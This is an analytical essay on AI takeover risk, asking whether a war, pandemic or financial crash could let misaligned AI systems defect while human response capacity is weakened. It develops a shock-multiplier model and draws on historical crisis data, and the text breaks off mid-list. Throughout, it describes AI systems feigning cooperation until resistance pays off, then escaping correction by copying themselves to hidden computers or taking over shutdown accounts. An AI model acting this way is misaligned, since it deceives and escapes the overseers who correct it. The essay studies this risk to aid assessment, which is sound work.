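# Whether an outside crisis could make AI systems' latent power decisive

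## The claim that a crisis could make AI power decisive

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, using tools to read files, run code, send messages or place orders. What it can do is limited by its skill and by its operators. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an agent's affordances, which are its opportunities to affect the world, from its permissions, which are the actions it has authority to take (in practice, what it may do without asking a person). For example, an agent with access to a social media site may be able to read and post there but not have its operators' permission to post.

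Companies, public bodies and individuals run AI agents for their own purposes. This creates a distributed AI presence, in which many systems with different owners and tasks are spread through the economy and government and none is dominant. The systems' latent power is what they could do with their existing access if they stopped cooperating. People can ordinarily contain this power by noticing a misbehaving system, cutting off its access and replacing it. Society's response capacity is the people, tools, money and authority available for that work. AI power becomes decisive when the systems can resist correction or shutdown and people cannot recover afterwards. The claim is that a war, a pandemic, a financial collapse or a large cyber incident could abruptly make latent power decisive, with no change in the systems' skills, because the crisis would weaken people faster than it weakened the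 systems.

### Why a misaligned system might behave well

A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, which can happen without anyone being malicious. Developers shape an AI system by training it, and they cannot simply inspect the result to learn what it will aim at in situations the training did not cover. Stix and colleagues list several hypotheses about how unintended aims might arise. The developers may have specified the wrong goal. The system may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions. Or resources and continued operation may be useful for achieving a goal that looks harmless.

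Misalignment may not be visible in a system's behavior. Suppose a system can plan and has aims of its own. It would achieve C of those aims by continuing to cooperate and V if it were free of human control, and an attempt at resistance would succeed with probability p. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown and achieves nothing, resistance is worthwhile only when pV is greater than C. A system that stood to gain ten times as much from freedom as from cooperation would therefore still cooperate if its chance of success were below one in ten. While response capacity is intact, p is close to zero for nearly any attempt, so a misaligned system has reason to act like a well-aligned one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the field's usual term, "treacherous turn", for the case where a system looks aligned in training but shows different priorities once it is capable enough. Defection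 is the deliberate move from cooperation to resisting human control.

A crisis can change both sides of that inequality. It can raise p by removing the people and tools that would have stopped the attempt, and it can lower C because a collapsing economy has less to offer a system that keeps cooperating. Neither change requires the system to become more capable.

### The hopeful view and the objection to it

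Much of the older literature on AI catastrophe describes one system rapidly outgrowing all others. Many researchers now expect more gradual progress, and some find this reassuring. Collier makes the case for this view in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and will fail because nobody solves a hard technical problem without learning from mistakes. Collier replies that humanity is limited to one attempt only if capability jumps. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, developers can release imperfect systems, watch them fail, and fix the faults in the next version.

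Collier's example of such a repair is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage at a journalist. Such overt hostility had become extremely rare by 2025, though Collier grants that the techniques that worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on more autonomous successors. The review's second reason for hope is that even *AI 2027*, a scenario Collier considers relatively extreme, predicts that several competing AI systems will grow more capable and more power-seeking over years, which would give people many chances to catch them.

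Having many AI systems is not in itself a safeguard. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a possible "patchwork" general intelligence, in which agents that are each less general than humans combine complementary skills, either inside group agents such as fully automated firms or through markets. The whole can then be more capable than any member. The hopeful view holds only if this whole does not become uncontrollable before people have had the chance to correct it.

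*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post on sudden jumps in AI capability, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separating two claims that are often treated as one. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Collier similarly suggests, in a reply in the discussion of *contra collier on iabied*, that the real crux is "whether gradualism implies having more than one shot".

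The objection from an outside crisis applies to this step. Control depends on the balance between what AI systems can do and what people can do about it, and the case for gradualism concerns only the AI side. Even if AI capability rises smoothly for a decade, a crisis could halve people's capacity to respond in two weeks. The critical try would then come at a time no developer chose, with whatever systems were running. Lessons from earlier failures would still be useful, but people would have learned them while their capacity to respond was intact.

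### Christiano's argument

The best-known statement of the idea takes up a few paragraphs of Christiano (2019), *What failure looks like*. The essay describes two ways in which things go wrong if nobody solves the problem of making AI systems try to do what their developers want. In one, society becomes ever better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reported crime or paper wealth, and gradually loses its hold on what it actually cares about. The outside crisis belongs to the other, which grows out of it. One can set the reasoning out as follows:

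1. Society hands more and more of its work to automated systems, until it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, one in which many systems fail together.
2. Some of these systems seek influence, and have behaved well because being useful was the best way to get it.
3. Once recovery from a correlated failure is impossible, their incentives change. They have more to gain from holding influence after the catastrophe than from keeping to the existing rules.
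4. The first moment at which recovery is impossible will probably fall in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.
5. A few systems go wrong in response to a local shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, and more systems fail in turn.
6. Afterwards people face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

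People could come to depend on AI systems, as in step 1, without being reckless. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that he could not explain what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse and already trusts other people to run it towards ends he likes. He does not think a world in which only AI systems understand some things is inherently bad. But in such a world, fewer people could take over the work at short notice.

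Step 2 rests on how training selects systems. Training tries a very large number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would also score well, because scoring well is how it gets influence. Rewarding systems for seeming straightforward would only give such a system a reason to seem straightforward. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce these systems, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. He is somewhat reassured that training changes successful systems a little at a time, so it might settle on roughly the right aims before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Early trouble would look like isolated scandals, such as an automated company taking money and disappearing. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never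 see a medium-sized one, and so may lack the will to adopt an expensive remedy.

Steps 1 and 4 are compatible if society's margin for recovery shrinks year by year and also drops sharply, but temporarily, in each crisis. The margin is then likely to first reach zero during a crisis. The steps seem to conflict because step 1 has society passing a point of no recovery through growing dependence, which sounds like a slow process, while step 4 has it passing the same point in a crisis.

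How likely this is depends on quantities that the essay does not discuss. Suppose the margin falls by s points a year, a serious crisis temporarily removes D points, and such crises arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year. A crisis can be the first occasion only during the last D/s years before drift alone would have exhausted the margin, and the chance that at least one crisis arrives in that period is 1 − e^(−λD/s). As an illustration, a drift of 2 points a year and a crisis depth of 10 points give a period of five years. If crises that deep come once every three years on average, the chance is about 81 percent. If they come once every fifty years, it is under 10 percent, and society most likely passes the point of no recovery through drift alone. Small disruptions are common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active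 state-based conflicts in 2024, the most in a series that starts in 1946. But most of those wars do little to reduce response capacity outside their own region, and the "probably" in step 4 is justified only if crises are both deep and frequent compared with the pace of automation.

Christiano does not treat a crisis as necessary. He describes a bloodless scenario in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated institution beneath them ignores it. Their emergency response relies on the same automated systems and fails in the same way.

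### Defection and breakdown

In step 3, the systems defect, meaning that they stop behaving as intended because their incentives have changed. The systems in step 5 may have no hidden aims, but they fail because the crisis creates conditions unlike those in their training. For example, a system trained to route freight in a functioning economy receives unfamiliar inputs and produces bad routes, which cause errors in other systems that use them as inputs. Fear and the collapse of normal incentives make people fail too, which adds to the damage.

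The essay moves between the two routes with little comment, which is somewhat justified. Christiano says there is no clean line between a system whose crude goal has broken down and one that was never pursuing the intended goal. In the middle of a crisis, the two might look identical from outside. The routes also reinforce each other, because a breakdown in harmless systems can create an opening for influence-seeking systems.

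Still, an assessor should distinguish breakdown from defection, because they lead to different outcomes. A pure breakdown can ruin a society, but it cannot by itself give AI systems decisive power, since it leaves nothing that resists correction. Engineers who survive the failure can switch the freight system off and start again, if they still have the means. Step 6 requires influence-seeking systems to be present after the crisis. The argument therefore claims more than that brittle automation is dangerous in a crisis, and evidence of brittleness supports only part of it. Unlike breakdown, defection also requires systems that can recognise that their position has improved.

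### Two later accounts, and where the crisis goes in them

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops the slow half of the story. She contrasts a decisive hypothesis, on which an abrupt large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI destroys humanity or its prospects, with an accumulative one. According to the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller AI-induced disruptions weakens society's resilience until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". (Her "decisive" describes how suddenly a catastrophe arrives. It does not refer to the amount of power that AI systems hold.)

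She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public argument nearly impossible, household devices have become entry points for criminals, surveillance has spread through both democracies and autocracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, years of accumulated distrust turn into unrest, and minor errors in AI systems become major ones under the unfamiliar strain. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

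Kasirzadeh's mechanism resembles Christiano's cascade, but it doesn't require an AI system to seek influence, and it ends in the collapse of civilisation, with no AI system necessarily in charge of what remains. In her account, if erosion has gone far enough, a modest disturbance is enough to cause the collapse, so the particular trigger matters less than the state of the society it strikes. She mentions outside events only as a further stress on a weakened world. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis behind it. It is a reason to consider how weakened a society already is, and not only the size of the shock.

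Stix and colleagues come closer to the question of AI power in their November 2025 Apollo Research report. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could acquire, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once a catalyst appears. Society may reach that state because people hand over access under economic and strategic pressure, or because AI systems get around their limits. In their account, the catalyst is always a malfunction, either misalignment or what the report calls pure malfunction, an error that doesn't stem from a misaligned aim. As an example of pure malfunction, they cite the rare string "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made early GPT models answer as though someone had asked about the word "distribute". They consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction of either kind.

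So this scheme has no separate place for a war or a pandemic, but such a crisis can still fit within it. The definition depends on whether an AI system's access is *sufficient*, which in turn depends on what people could do to stop the system. A crisis that halves their capacity to respond can therefore make previously harmless access sufficient, even if no one grants the system new permissions. A crisis may also provoke the malfunction by exposing systems to untested conditions. The report allows for something like this by treating every change in a system's capabilities, setting or permissions as running the risk again.

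The report concludes that a society in a state of vulnerability would in most cases eventually lose control. This needs careful interpretation because almost any recurring risk comes true over an unlimited period. A yearly chance of 1 percent becomes about 63 percent over a century, while a yearly chance of 0.01 percent becomes about 1 percent, and the report's theoretical argument provides no way to distinguish between these cases. A severe crisis matters to an assessor because it could temporarily raise the yearly chance.

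Little has been published on outside crises in particular. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars that are not between great powers raise the expected harm from loss of control. They propose that such wars might push armed forces to deploy less reliable systems in haste, lead fragile states to substitute AI for missing officials, and make emerging trouble harder to observe and attribute. They call this the most speculative part of their study, decline to quantify it, and note that all of it depends on the warring parties obtaining highly capable AI. This part is best read as a list of mechanisms worth investigating, none of which they have shown to be strong.

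### What counts as an exogenous crisis

An exogenous crisis is a severe disruption that misaligned AI systems did not bring about, even if AI technology was involved. A power grid failure is exogenous if a government or a criminal gang used AI tools to cause it, because people chose the aim, but not if a misaligned system caused it to weaken its overseers. A market crash that trading software causes by error is also exogenous. If people start a war and a misaligned system later works to prolong it, the outbreak is exogenous and the prolonging is defection. Kasirzadeh's grid attack may or may not be exogenous, because she calls it orchestrated and AI-driven but does not say whose aim it served.

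Whether an AI system causes a crisis or exploits one that arises independently affects which evidence is reassuring. A misaligned system would have to be very powerful to engineer a catastrophe, so tests showing that current systems could not do so are evidence against that danger. They are much weaker evidence against the danger from an outside crisis, because a system far too weak to start a war might still be strong enough to exploit one. There is also a long historical record of how often wars and pandemics occur, most of it from before AI existed.

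*From Regions to the World* (Davies, 2024), a comparative history of crises, distinguishes societies overwhelmed by an unforeseen shock from societies in which pressure had built up for decades before some event triggered the crisis. The volcanic eruption of 536 was an unforeseen shock. It dimmed the sun for almost two years and lowered global temperature by up to 2.7 degrees, plague followed in 541, and empires that had been relatively stable went into crisis. The European famine of 1315 to 1317 followed a long buildup of pressure. A cold, wet summer set it off, but the weather was less extraordinary than after 536; population had been pressing on the land for some sixty years, and the system had no slack left. Davies adds that historians argue endlessly over which description fits a given crisis.

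A crisis that made AI power decisive might well resemble the famine of 1315 more than the volcanic winter of 536. An outside event would trigger it, but it would be so damaging because society had come to depend on automated systems through years of separate and mostly reasonable decisions. The crisis would be exogenous only in its trigger, so the outcome could not be put down to bad luck.

### The four conditions

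By December 2026, more than a billion people use AI in some form, and AI agents are in routine use. Working alone or in large teams, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These figures are a poor guide to latent power, which depends on what operators let the systems access. A coding agent confined to a test machine adds very little latent power, even if many copies are running, while a single agent with authority over payments or network access may add a good deal.

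For an exogenous crisis to make AI power decisive, four things must hold together, and an assessor has to check each of them:

1. The shock favours the AI side. It must reduce response capacity by more than it reduces what the AI systems can do. A blackout that stops the data centres along with the control rooms might do the opposite.
2. The systems have enough access. Their affordances and permissions, including any they receive during the emergency, must reach things that matter, such as money, communications, supplies, weapons or the controls of other computers.
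3. The systems act or fail together. One defector among thousands of cooperative systems leaves people with plenty of help against it. Either many misaligned systems must defect in the same crisis, or a shared weakness must bring many systems down at once and leave influence-seeking ones in place.
4. People cannot recover in time. A crisis keeps response capacity low only for a certain period, its window. The AI systems must put themselves beyond correction before the window closes. If people regain control after a terrible month, AI power was dangerous but it was not decisive.

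The conclusion requires all four conditions to hold, and they are unlikely to be independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the chance of all four holding. For example, a crisis that disables human overseers gives their employers a reason to widen the permissions of the AI systems that still work, and it also delays recovery. To use invented figures, four independent conditions with a 30 percent chance each have a 0.8 percent chance of all holding. If the first has a 30 percent chance and each later one has a 60 percent chance once those before it hold, the result is about 6.5 percent, eight times as large. This difference is a reason to estimate each condition's probability assuming the earlier ones hold.

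## Estimating how far a shock moves the balance between people and AI systems

A ratio makes it easier to judge how far a shock favours the AI side. Let R be the AI systems' latent power divided by response capacity. People can correct or shut down systems that misbehave when R is below 1, but not when it is 1 or more.

Nobody has measured R, and most of the numbers below are invented to show which quantities in the model matter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that AI risk modelling puts less emphasis on numbers than financial risk modelling does. The paper treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two risks with separate pathways, whereas in this model they are two ways for R to reach the same threshold.

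### The shock multiplier

A crisis that removes a share d of response capacity and a share a of AI power multiplies R by (1 − a)/(1 − d), the shock multiplier. If an epidemic keeps three quarters of responders from working while data centres run as usual, d is 75 percent, a is zero and the multiplier is 4. If the same crisis also cuts off half of AI power, the multiplier is 2. Equal losses on both sides give a multiplier of 1, however severe the crisis is. If a war removes half of response capacity but 90 percent of AI power, the multiplier is 0.2, so people end up poorer but better able to control the remaining AI systems.

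The multiplier rises steeply as the loss of response capacity approaches 100 percent. If AI power is unaffected, a 75 percent loss gives a multiplier of 4, a 90 percent loss gives 10, and a 95 percent loss gives 20. An assessor who is unsure whether a tenth or a twentieth of responders would still be working therefore can't tell whether the multiplier is 10 or 20. Small errors in estimating the loss of AI power matter much less while most systems keep running, because losing a tenth of AI power lowers the multiplier by only a tenth.

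A multiplier of 4 has the same effect on R as two doublings of AI power. Let D be the number of years R takes to double in ordinary times. R may not grow at the same pace as AI systems' skills, because it also depends on their access and on changes in response capacity. If R is 1/4 and D is one year, gradual growth would bring R to the threshold of 1 in two years, while a crisis with a multiplier of 4 would bring it there at once. If D is three years, the same crisis brings the crossing forward by six years. A crisis that leaves R below 1 can still push it higher than it has ever been, and past observations of AI behaviour are a weaker guide at that level.

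### The chance that a crisis comes first

Suppose R starts at 1/8, so that gradual growth alone would bring it to 1 in three doublings, or 3D years. Suppose also that crises that multiply R by at least m occur at a rate of 0.2/m a year. Crises that at least double R then occur once a decade on average, and those that at least quadruple it occur once every twenty years.

At any moment, a crisis needs a multiplier of at least 1/R to reach the threshold, and such crises arrive at a rate of 0.2R a year. The rate is 2.5 percent a year at the start and 10 percent a year by the time R is 1/2. Adding it up over the 3D years before gradual growth would reach the threshold gives

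∫ 0.2 · (1/8) · 2^(t/D) dt, from t = 0 to 3D, = 0.2 · (7/8) · D/ln 2 ≈ 0.2525 · D.

If crises arrive independently, the chance that the first crossing happens during a crisis is 1 − exp(−0.2525 · D). This chance is about 22 percent when R doubles every year and about 53 percent when it doubles every three years.

The slower transition gives the higher figure because R goes through the same three doublings but spends three times as long at each level. A crisis of any given size therefore has three times as long to occur while R is high enough for it to be decisive. The last doubling contributes four sevenths of the total because a multiplier of 2 or less is enough by then.

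Physicists have found the same effect of speed in a different model. In *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation* (2017), Herbert and Bouchet study a particle shaken by random noise in a valley whose side is sinking. If the side sinks fast and the noise is weak, the particle leaves only after the barrier has gone. Whether it escapes earlier depends on a single number that rises with the noise and falls with the speed of sinking. When that number is above about 4, the particle on average escapes before the barrier disappears. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) makes a similar comparison with two time series. Early escape plays no role in the output of a climate model, where the drift is fast compared with the noise, but in an ice-core record with slow drift the estimated escape comes well before the threshold. Both papers concern continual small disturbances,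 so they support the direction of the result but not its size.

A slow transition is not necessarily more dangerous than a fast one. In the example, R is certain to pass the threshold within three years if it doubles every year, but has only about a 10 percent chance of crossing in that time if it doubles every three years. A slow transition also gives people time to build up response capacity, though it changes the kind of crossing they should prepare for. Halting the growth of R below the threshold would not remove the danger. If R stayed at 1/4, sufficient crises would arrive at a rate of 5 percent a year, and the chance of at least one in twenty years would be 63 percent.

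### Which assumptions carry the result

In general, if crises with a multiplier of at least m arrive at a rate of λ/m^α a year and R starts at R₀, the chance is 1 − exp(−λD(1 − R₀^α)/(α ln 2)). A higher α makes large multipliers rarer.

| Assumption changed | Chance if D = 1 | Chance if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (R starts at 1/8, rate 0.2/m) | 22% | 53% |
| R starts at 1/64 | 25% | 57% |
| Crises are half as frequent | 12% | 32% |
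| Every crisis also removes half of AI power | 12% | 32% |
| No multiplier exceeds 2 (larger ones count as 2) | 13% | 35% |
| Rate is 0.2/m² | 13% | 35% |
| Rate is 0.2/m⁴ | 7% | 19% |

The result depends mainly on how often crises occur, how their sizes are distributed and how much they damage the AI systems. The starting value, which is the hardest number to know, has little effect.

The assumed rate of 0.2/m is more pessimistic than it looks. If crises leave AI power untouched, this rate means one crisis every five years, equally likely to remove any share of response capacity from none to all. Half of all crises would then remove more than half of that capacity. The chance that a given crisis reaches the threshold is R, so at R = 1/8, one crisis in eight would reach it.

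Past economic shocks were much milder than those in the example. Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, collected falls of roughly 10 percent or more in consumption or output per person, using records for up to 36 countries that in some cases go back to 1870. They express the size of a fall b as 1/(1 − b), the ratio of normal to disaster consumption, which has the same form as the shock multiplier when a is zero. Such falls began in about 3.8 percent of years in a given country, and the average fall in consumption was 21.5 percent. The exponent is about 4 for falls above 27.5 percent and higher for smaller ones. On these figures, a country's consumption halves roughly once in 600 years, while the example assumes that response capacity halves once a decade.

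If response capacity fell only as much as consumption, the chance of a first crossing in a crisis would drop to between 1 and 2 percent for D = 1 and about 4 percent for D = 3. But response capacity could fall much further than consumption, because it depends on small groups of specialists and on officials who have other emergencies to handle. Suppose the remaining share of response capacity is the fourth power of the remaining share of consumption, so a 30 percent fall in consumption means a 76 percent loss of response capacity. The chances would then be about 5 percent for D = 1 and 14 percent for D = 3. These are still well below the original 22 and 53 percent because economic disasters of any size are infrequent.

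Overcoming Bias' *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* uses an earlier version of Barro and Jin's work, with an estimated exponent near 5, to argue that economic downturns lack the long tail that would make them a threat to civilisation. This is fair for downturns, but an outside crisis could make AI power decisive without ending civilisation by itself. Barro and Jin also point out that data tend to be missing for the largest disasters, sometimes because the government has collapsed or is at war, and that even 5,000 yearly observations could easily contain no example of an event with a 0.01 percent chance of happening each year.

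Epidemics have a heavier tail. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied outbreaks from 1600 to 1945 and found that the frequency of intense ones falls off with an exponent of only 0.71. That exponent should not be put into the formula, because their measure of intensity is deaths per head of world population per year, not loss of response capacity. Using it with λ still at 0.2 would raise the results to 27 and 61 percent. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand a year. If response capacity had fallen only in proportion to those deaths, the multiplier would have been less than 1.01. A large loss of capacity would have to come mostly from illness, fear and closed workplaces.

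They also found that the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold, which makes a constant arrival rate a poor assumption for the model. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was likely to occur once every 91 years at the time, but only once every 400 years at the frequency of outbreaks seen from 2000 to 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would fall to 127 years. An assessor who took λ from the wrong period could therefore be wrong by a factor of four before considering AI.

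### How long the lead must last

The timing calculation counts every time R rises above 1, even if it stays there only for an afternoon. The duration condition requires R to stay above 1 long enough for the AI systems to make their gain permanent, for example by copying themselves to computers nobody can find or by taking over the accounts people would use to shut them down. R can fall back below 1 well before the window closes, since people may need only part of their capacity back to regain the advantage.

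The speed of recovery matters at least as much as the depth of the shock. Suppose the multiplier R halves every h weeks as people return to work. A crisis that lifts R to 2 then keeps it above the threshold for h weeks, and one that lifts it to 4 does so for 2h weeks. If the AI systems need τ weeks to make their gain permanent, the crisis has to lift R to at least 2^(τ/h). In the original example with D = 1, the chance of a lasting crossing in a crisis falls from 22 to 12 percent if τ equals h, and to 3 percent if τ is three times h.

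A larger lead could allow faster entrenchment, so the time needed may not be fixed. The mathematics of tipping points, where a system slides into a different state once some condition passes a threshold, offers a comparison. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) shows that, for slow changes, a system recovers after the condition crosses the threshold and comes back if the peak excess multiplied by the square of the time above the threshold stays under a limit that depends on the system. In the paper's simplified model of the Indian monsoon, the condition is the share of sunlight reflected back to space. The monsoon survives a peak excess of 0.02 lasting 11 time units but shuts down after one of 0.03 lasting 13.3.

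That rule overestimates how long a system can tolerate a large shock. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) show in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* that for large excesses the tolerable time can be inversely proportional to the excess, rather than to its square root. When an abrupt shock pushes a system past the threshold by five times its earlier distance from it, the system tolerates the excess for 0.38 of its natural time units, whereas the formula for small excesses would give 1.40. Nobody has shown that control of AI systems has similar feedbacks, but if it does, a deep crisis could do lasting harm even if a shallow one of the same length would be harmless.

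Some windows are long. The economic disasters that Barro and Jin studied lasted about three and a half years on average from peak to trough, and they cite work finding that only about half of the typical fall in consumption is later reversed. In a crisis like that, the multiplier would never shrink back to 1.

### What other shock models correct

Engineers and financial economists have long studied things that can fail through either gradual decline or a sudden shock, and their work supports treating the two together. In credit-risk models, a firm defaults when the value of its assets falls to a threshold. If that value moves only smoothly, the models imply that some bonds should pay no premium for default risk, although in reality they do. *A structural approach to default modelling with pure jump processes* (2021) reports that adding sudden jumps raises the short-term probability of default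 and gives more realistic premiums. Similarly, an assessment of AI power that tracked only gradual growth could understate near-term risk.

The two kinds of crossing also differ in how much warning they give. *First Passage through a Continuous Barrier* (Guillaume, 2026) distinguishes crossings in which a process is touching the barrier just before it crosses from those in which it jumps over a remaining gap. An observer can anticipate the first kind by tracking each new closest approach, provided the process has not touched the barrier earlier and retreated. If the jumps come at unpredictable times, an observer cannot anticipate the second kind but can still estimate its rate. For AI power, watching R approach 1 would give notice of a gradual crossing, but the most anyone could say about a crossing in a crisis is how likely it is this year.

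Reliability engineering suggests three changes to the simple model. First, shocks may depend on the gradual process. In *Assessment of the maintenance cost and analysis of availability measures* (2024), the rate of fatal shocks depends on how worn the system already is. Something similar may hold for society. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the connected global system. A society that relied more on AI systems might have more frequent crises, or lose more response capacity in each one. The timing calculation would then understate the risk in later years.

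Second, a crisis that people survive may still weaken their position over time. *Reliability Analysis of Systems Subject To Mutually Dependent Competing Failure Processes* (2019) models shocks that are too weak to destroy a system but strong enough to make it wear out faster afterwards. If a crisis led firms to replace lost staff with AI systems, D itself would shrink. Third, the threshold may move. *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (2010) describes systems that a large but survivable shock leaves more vulnerable to the next one, as when a structure cracks, and extends the approach to systems that become tougher. Institutions might become tougher if they learn from the crisis, or weaker if it exhausts them.

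A laboratory experiment suggests that the speed of a change in R may matter as well as its level. Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith (2026), in *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system*, heated a wire grid inside a tube of flowing air, where heat and sound can reinforce each other until the air oscillates loudly. When they raised the heater voltage very slowly, the tube stayed quiet until about 2.26 volts. A gradual rise to 2.16 volts left it quiet in all ten trials, but a jump from 0.50 to 2.16 volts in less than a thousandth of a second set off oscillations in all ten. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) defines this kind of tipping as a single large disturbance pushing a system beyond the range from which it would return to its old state.

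Institutions might resemble the tube in this respect, because they can adapt to a gradual rise in R by hiring, retraining and rewriting procedures, but have no time to do so when the rise is sudden. The threshold in a crisis would then lie below 1. If a sudden rise to R = 1/2 were enough, the original 22 percent would become 34 percent. The experiment shows that such a gap between the two thresholds can exist in a physical system with strong feedback, but we can't infer from it how large the gap would be in a society.

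### From one ratio to things people can measure

R can differ between sectors of the same country. AI agents might run most of the payment system and very little of the electricity grid, so that R is close to 1 in payments and far below 1 in electricity. An average would not describe either sector accurately. People might recover from losing control of payments with help from the rest of the economy, unless the other sectors cannot operate without payments. R can also differ between countries, and a country whose own responders are overwhelmed may be able to call on a neighbour's. That help belongs in the denominator of R, but a worldwide crisis could remove it when every country needs it.

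Even within one sector, the multiplier depends on how the parts of response capacity combine. Suppose stopping a misbehaving system takes people to detect the fault, officials to authorise a shutdown and engineers to install a replacement. A crisis then removes 40 percent of each group. If the scarcest group sets the pace, 60 percent of response capacity remains and the multiplier is about 1.7. If the losses compound, because fewer faults are found, a smaller share of those lead to a shutdown order and a smaller share of orders are carried out, 22 percent remains and the multiplier is about 4.6.

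Where the threshold lies is also uncertain. Kasirzadeh suggests that setting critical thresholds for accumulating AI risks would take formal risk assessment, historical precedents, the judgment of varied experts and regular revision, and she leaves the values to other work. Defining the threshold as R = 1 does not establish how many engineers or how much computing power it corresponds to.

Assessors can nevertheless measure things that should move with each side of the ratio. For response capacity, these include:

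- the hours an organisation needs to restore a service with its AI systems switched off;
- the number of staff on a normal shift who can do the work without AI;
- the time it takes to withdraw an AI agent's access to accounts and machines;
- the number of people with authority to order a shutdown, and how many of them others can reach at night.

An assessor could estimate AI systems' power by recording the share of payments, shipments or software changes that agents can complete without a person's approval, and how many essential services depend on the same underlying model.

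Such measures give better estimates of a multiplier than of R. If a payments company can restore manual service in 6 hours with its full staff and in 24 hours with a quarter of them, the shortage makes its response take four times as long. Provided the AI systems would keep running, the multiplier for that service is about 4, and the company can estimate this without knowing whether R started at 1/8 or 1/64. The estimate is probably too low for a real defection, because a drill tests recovery from a fault, and a system resisting correction would also try to slow the recovery.

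## What wars, pandemics, financial collapses and cyber incidents do to each side

A drill can show how badly one company copes without part of its staff, but estimating the shock multiplier for a whole crisis also requires knowing what the crisis does to AI systems. Response capacity depends on people who are well enough to work and have time to spare, and on working tools and communications. AI systems depend on chips, electricity, network connections, money to pay for these, and a few technicians to keep the machines running. They can go without some of these for much longer than others. A data centre that loses grid power has generator fuel for perhaps a few days, but one that receives no new chips can keep working for years.

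The two sides may also be in different places. A hospital's staff live near the hospital, while the AI agents that handle its records may run on computers in another country. A regional disaster can then leave most of the staff unable to respond without affecting the agents, as long as the connection holds.

### Pandemics

COVID-19 kept many people from work but left data centres running. In England's National Health Service (NHS), sickness absence peaked at 6.1 percent of working days in April 2020, 5.7 percent in January 2021 and 6.7 percent in January 2022, according to *Large-scale COVID-19 asymptomatic testing using lateral flow devices*. Those peaks were 1.2 to 1.7 times the median for 2009 to 2019. Because absence is normally low, the increases reduced the share of staff at work only slightly, from about 96 to 94 percent in April 2020. If absence had been the only problem, the multiplier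 would have been about 1.03.

Some groups had more absences. *Absenteeism of Healthcare Personnel in the COVID-19 Era*, a review of 19 studies, includes a London hospital where 39 percent of 328 frontline physicians had at least one sickness absence between 16 March and 26 April 2020. They missed 1,240 days in total, so about 9 percent of all the physicians were away on an average day, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.1.

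These averages understate the risk to small teams. Suppose only three people in a company know how to withdraw an AI agent's access. If each is absent 9 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three are away less than 0.1 percent of the time. If each is absent 40 percent of the time, all three are away 6.4 percent of the time, and probably more if they share an office, because colleagues who do tend to fall ill together.

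Overload probably reduced capacity more than absence did. *Sickness absence rates in NHS England staff during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes demand for treatment surging while staff were off sick. Administrative offices were overloaded too. In the United States, new weekly claims for unemployment benefit rose from just over 200,000 to about 6 million within a month in early 2020, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew the decades-old programming language used in the state's systems. In England that autumn, contact tracers received nearly 16,000 positive test results late because a spreadsheet had run out of rows.

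If an office loses 5 percent of its staff while its workload doubles, it has less than half as much working time for each case. If its supervision of AI systems suffers in proportion, the multiplier is about 2.1, nearly all of it from the workload. Nobody measured how well people supervised AI systems during the pandemic, so extending the example of benefit offices to AI oversight is an inference.

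The COVID-19 pandemic strained hospital staffing for a long time. *The impact of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic on sickness absenteeism among hospital workers* reports that staff at a Brazilian hospital lost an average of 619 days a month to sickness before the pandemic, and at least 1,029 in every pandemic month studied. NHS absence was still above its pre-pandemic level when Blaaza, Shemtob and colleagues reviewed the figures in *A healing challenge* (2024). Because a pandemic strikes most countries within months of each other, few have spare staff to lend.

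A much worse pandemic could stop the machines too. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, describe a hypothetical case that proceeds in stages:

1. Illness, fear, quarantine and death keep staff away from power companies.
2. Over some weeks, crews fail to repair storm damage quickly enough, and small blackouts follow.
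3. Supply and demand for electricity fall out of balance, power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff remain to restart them.
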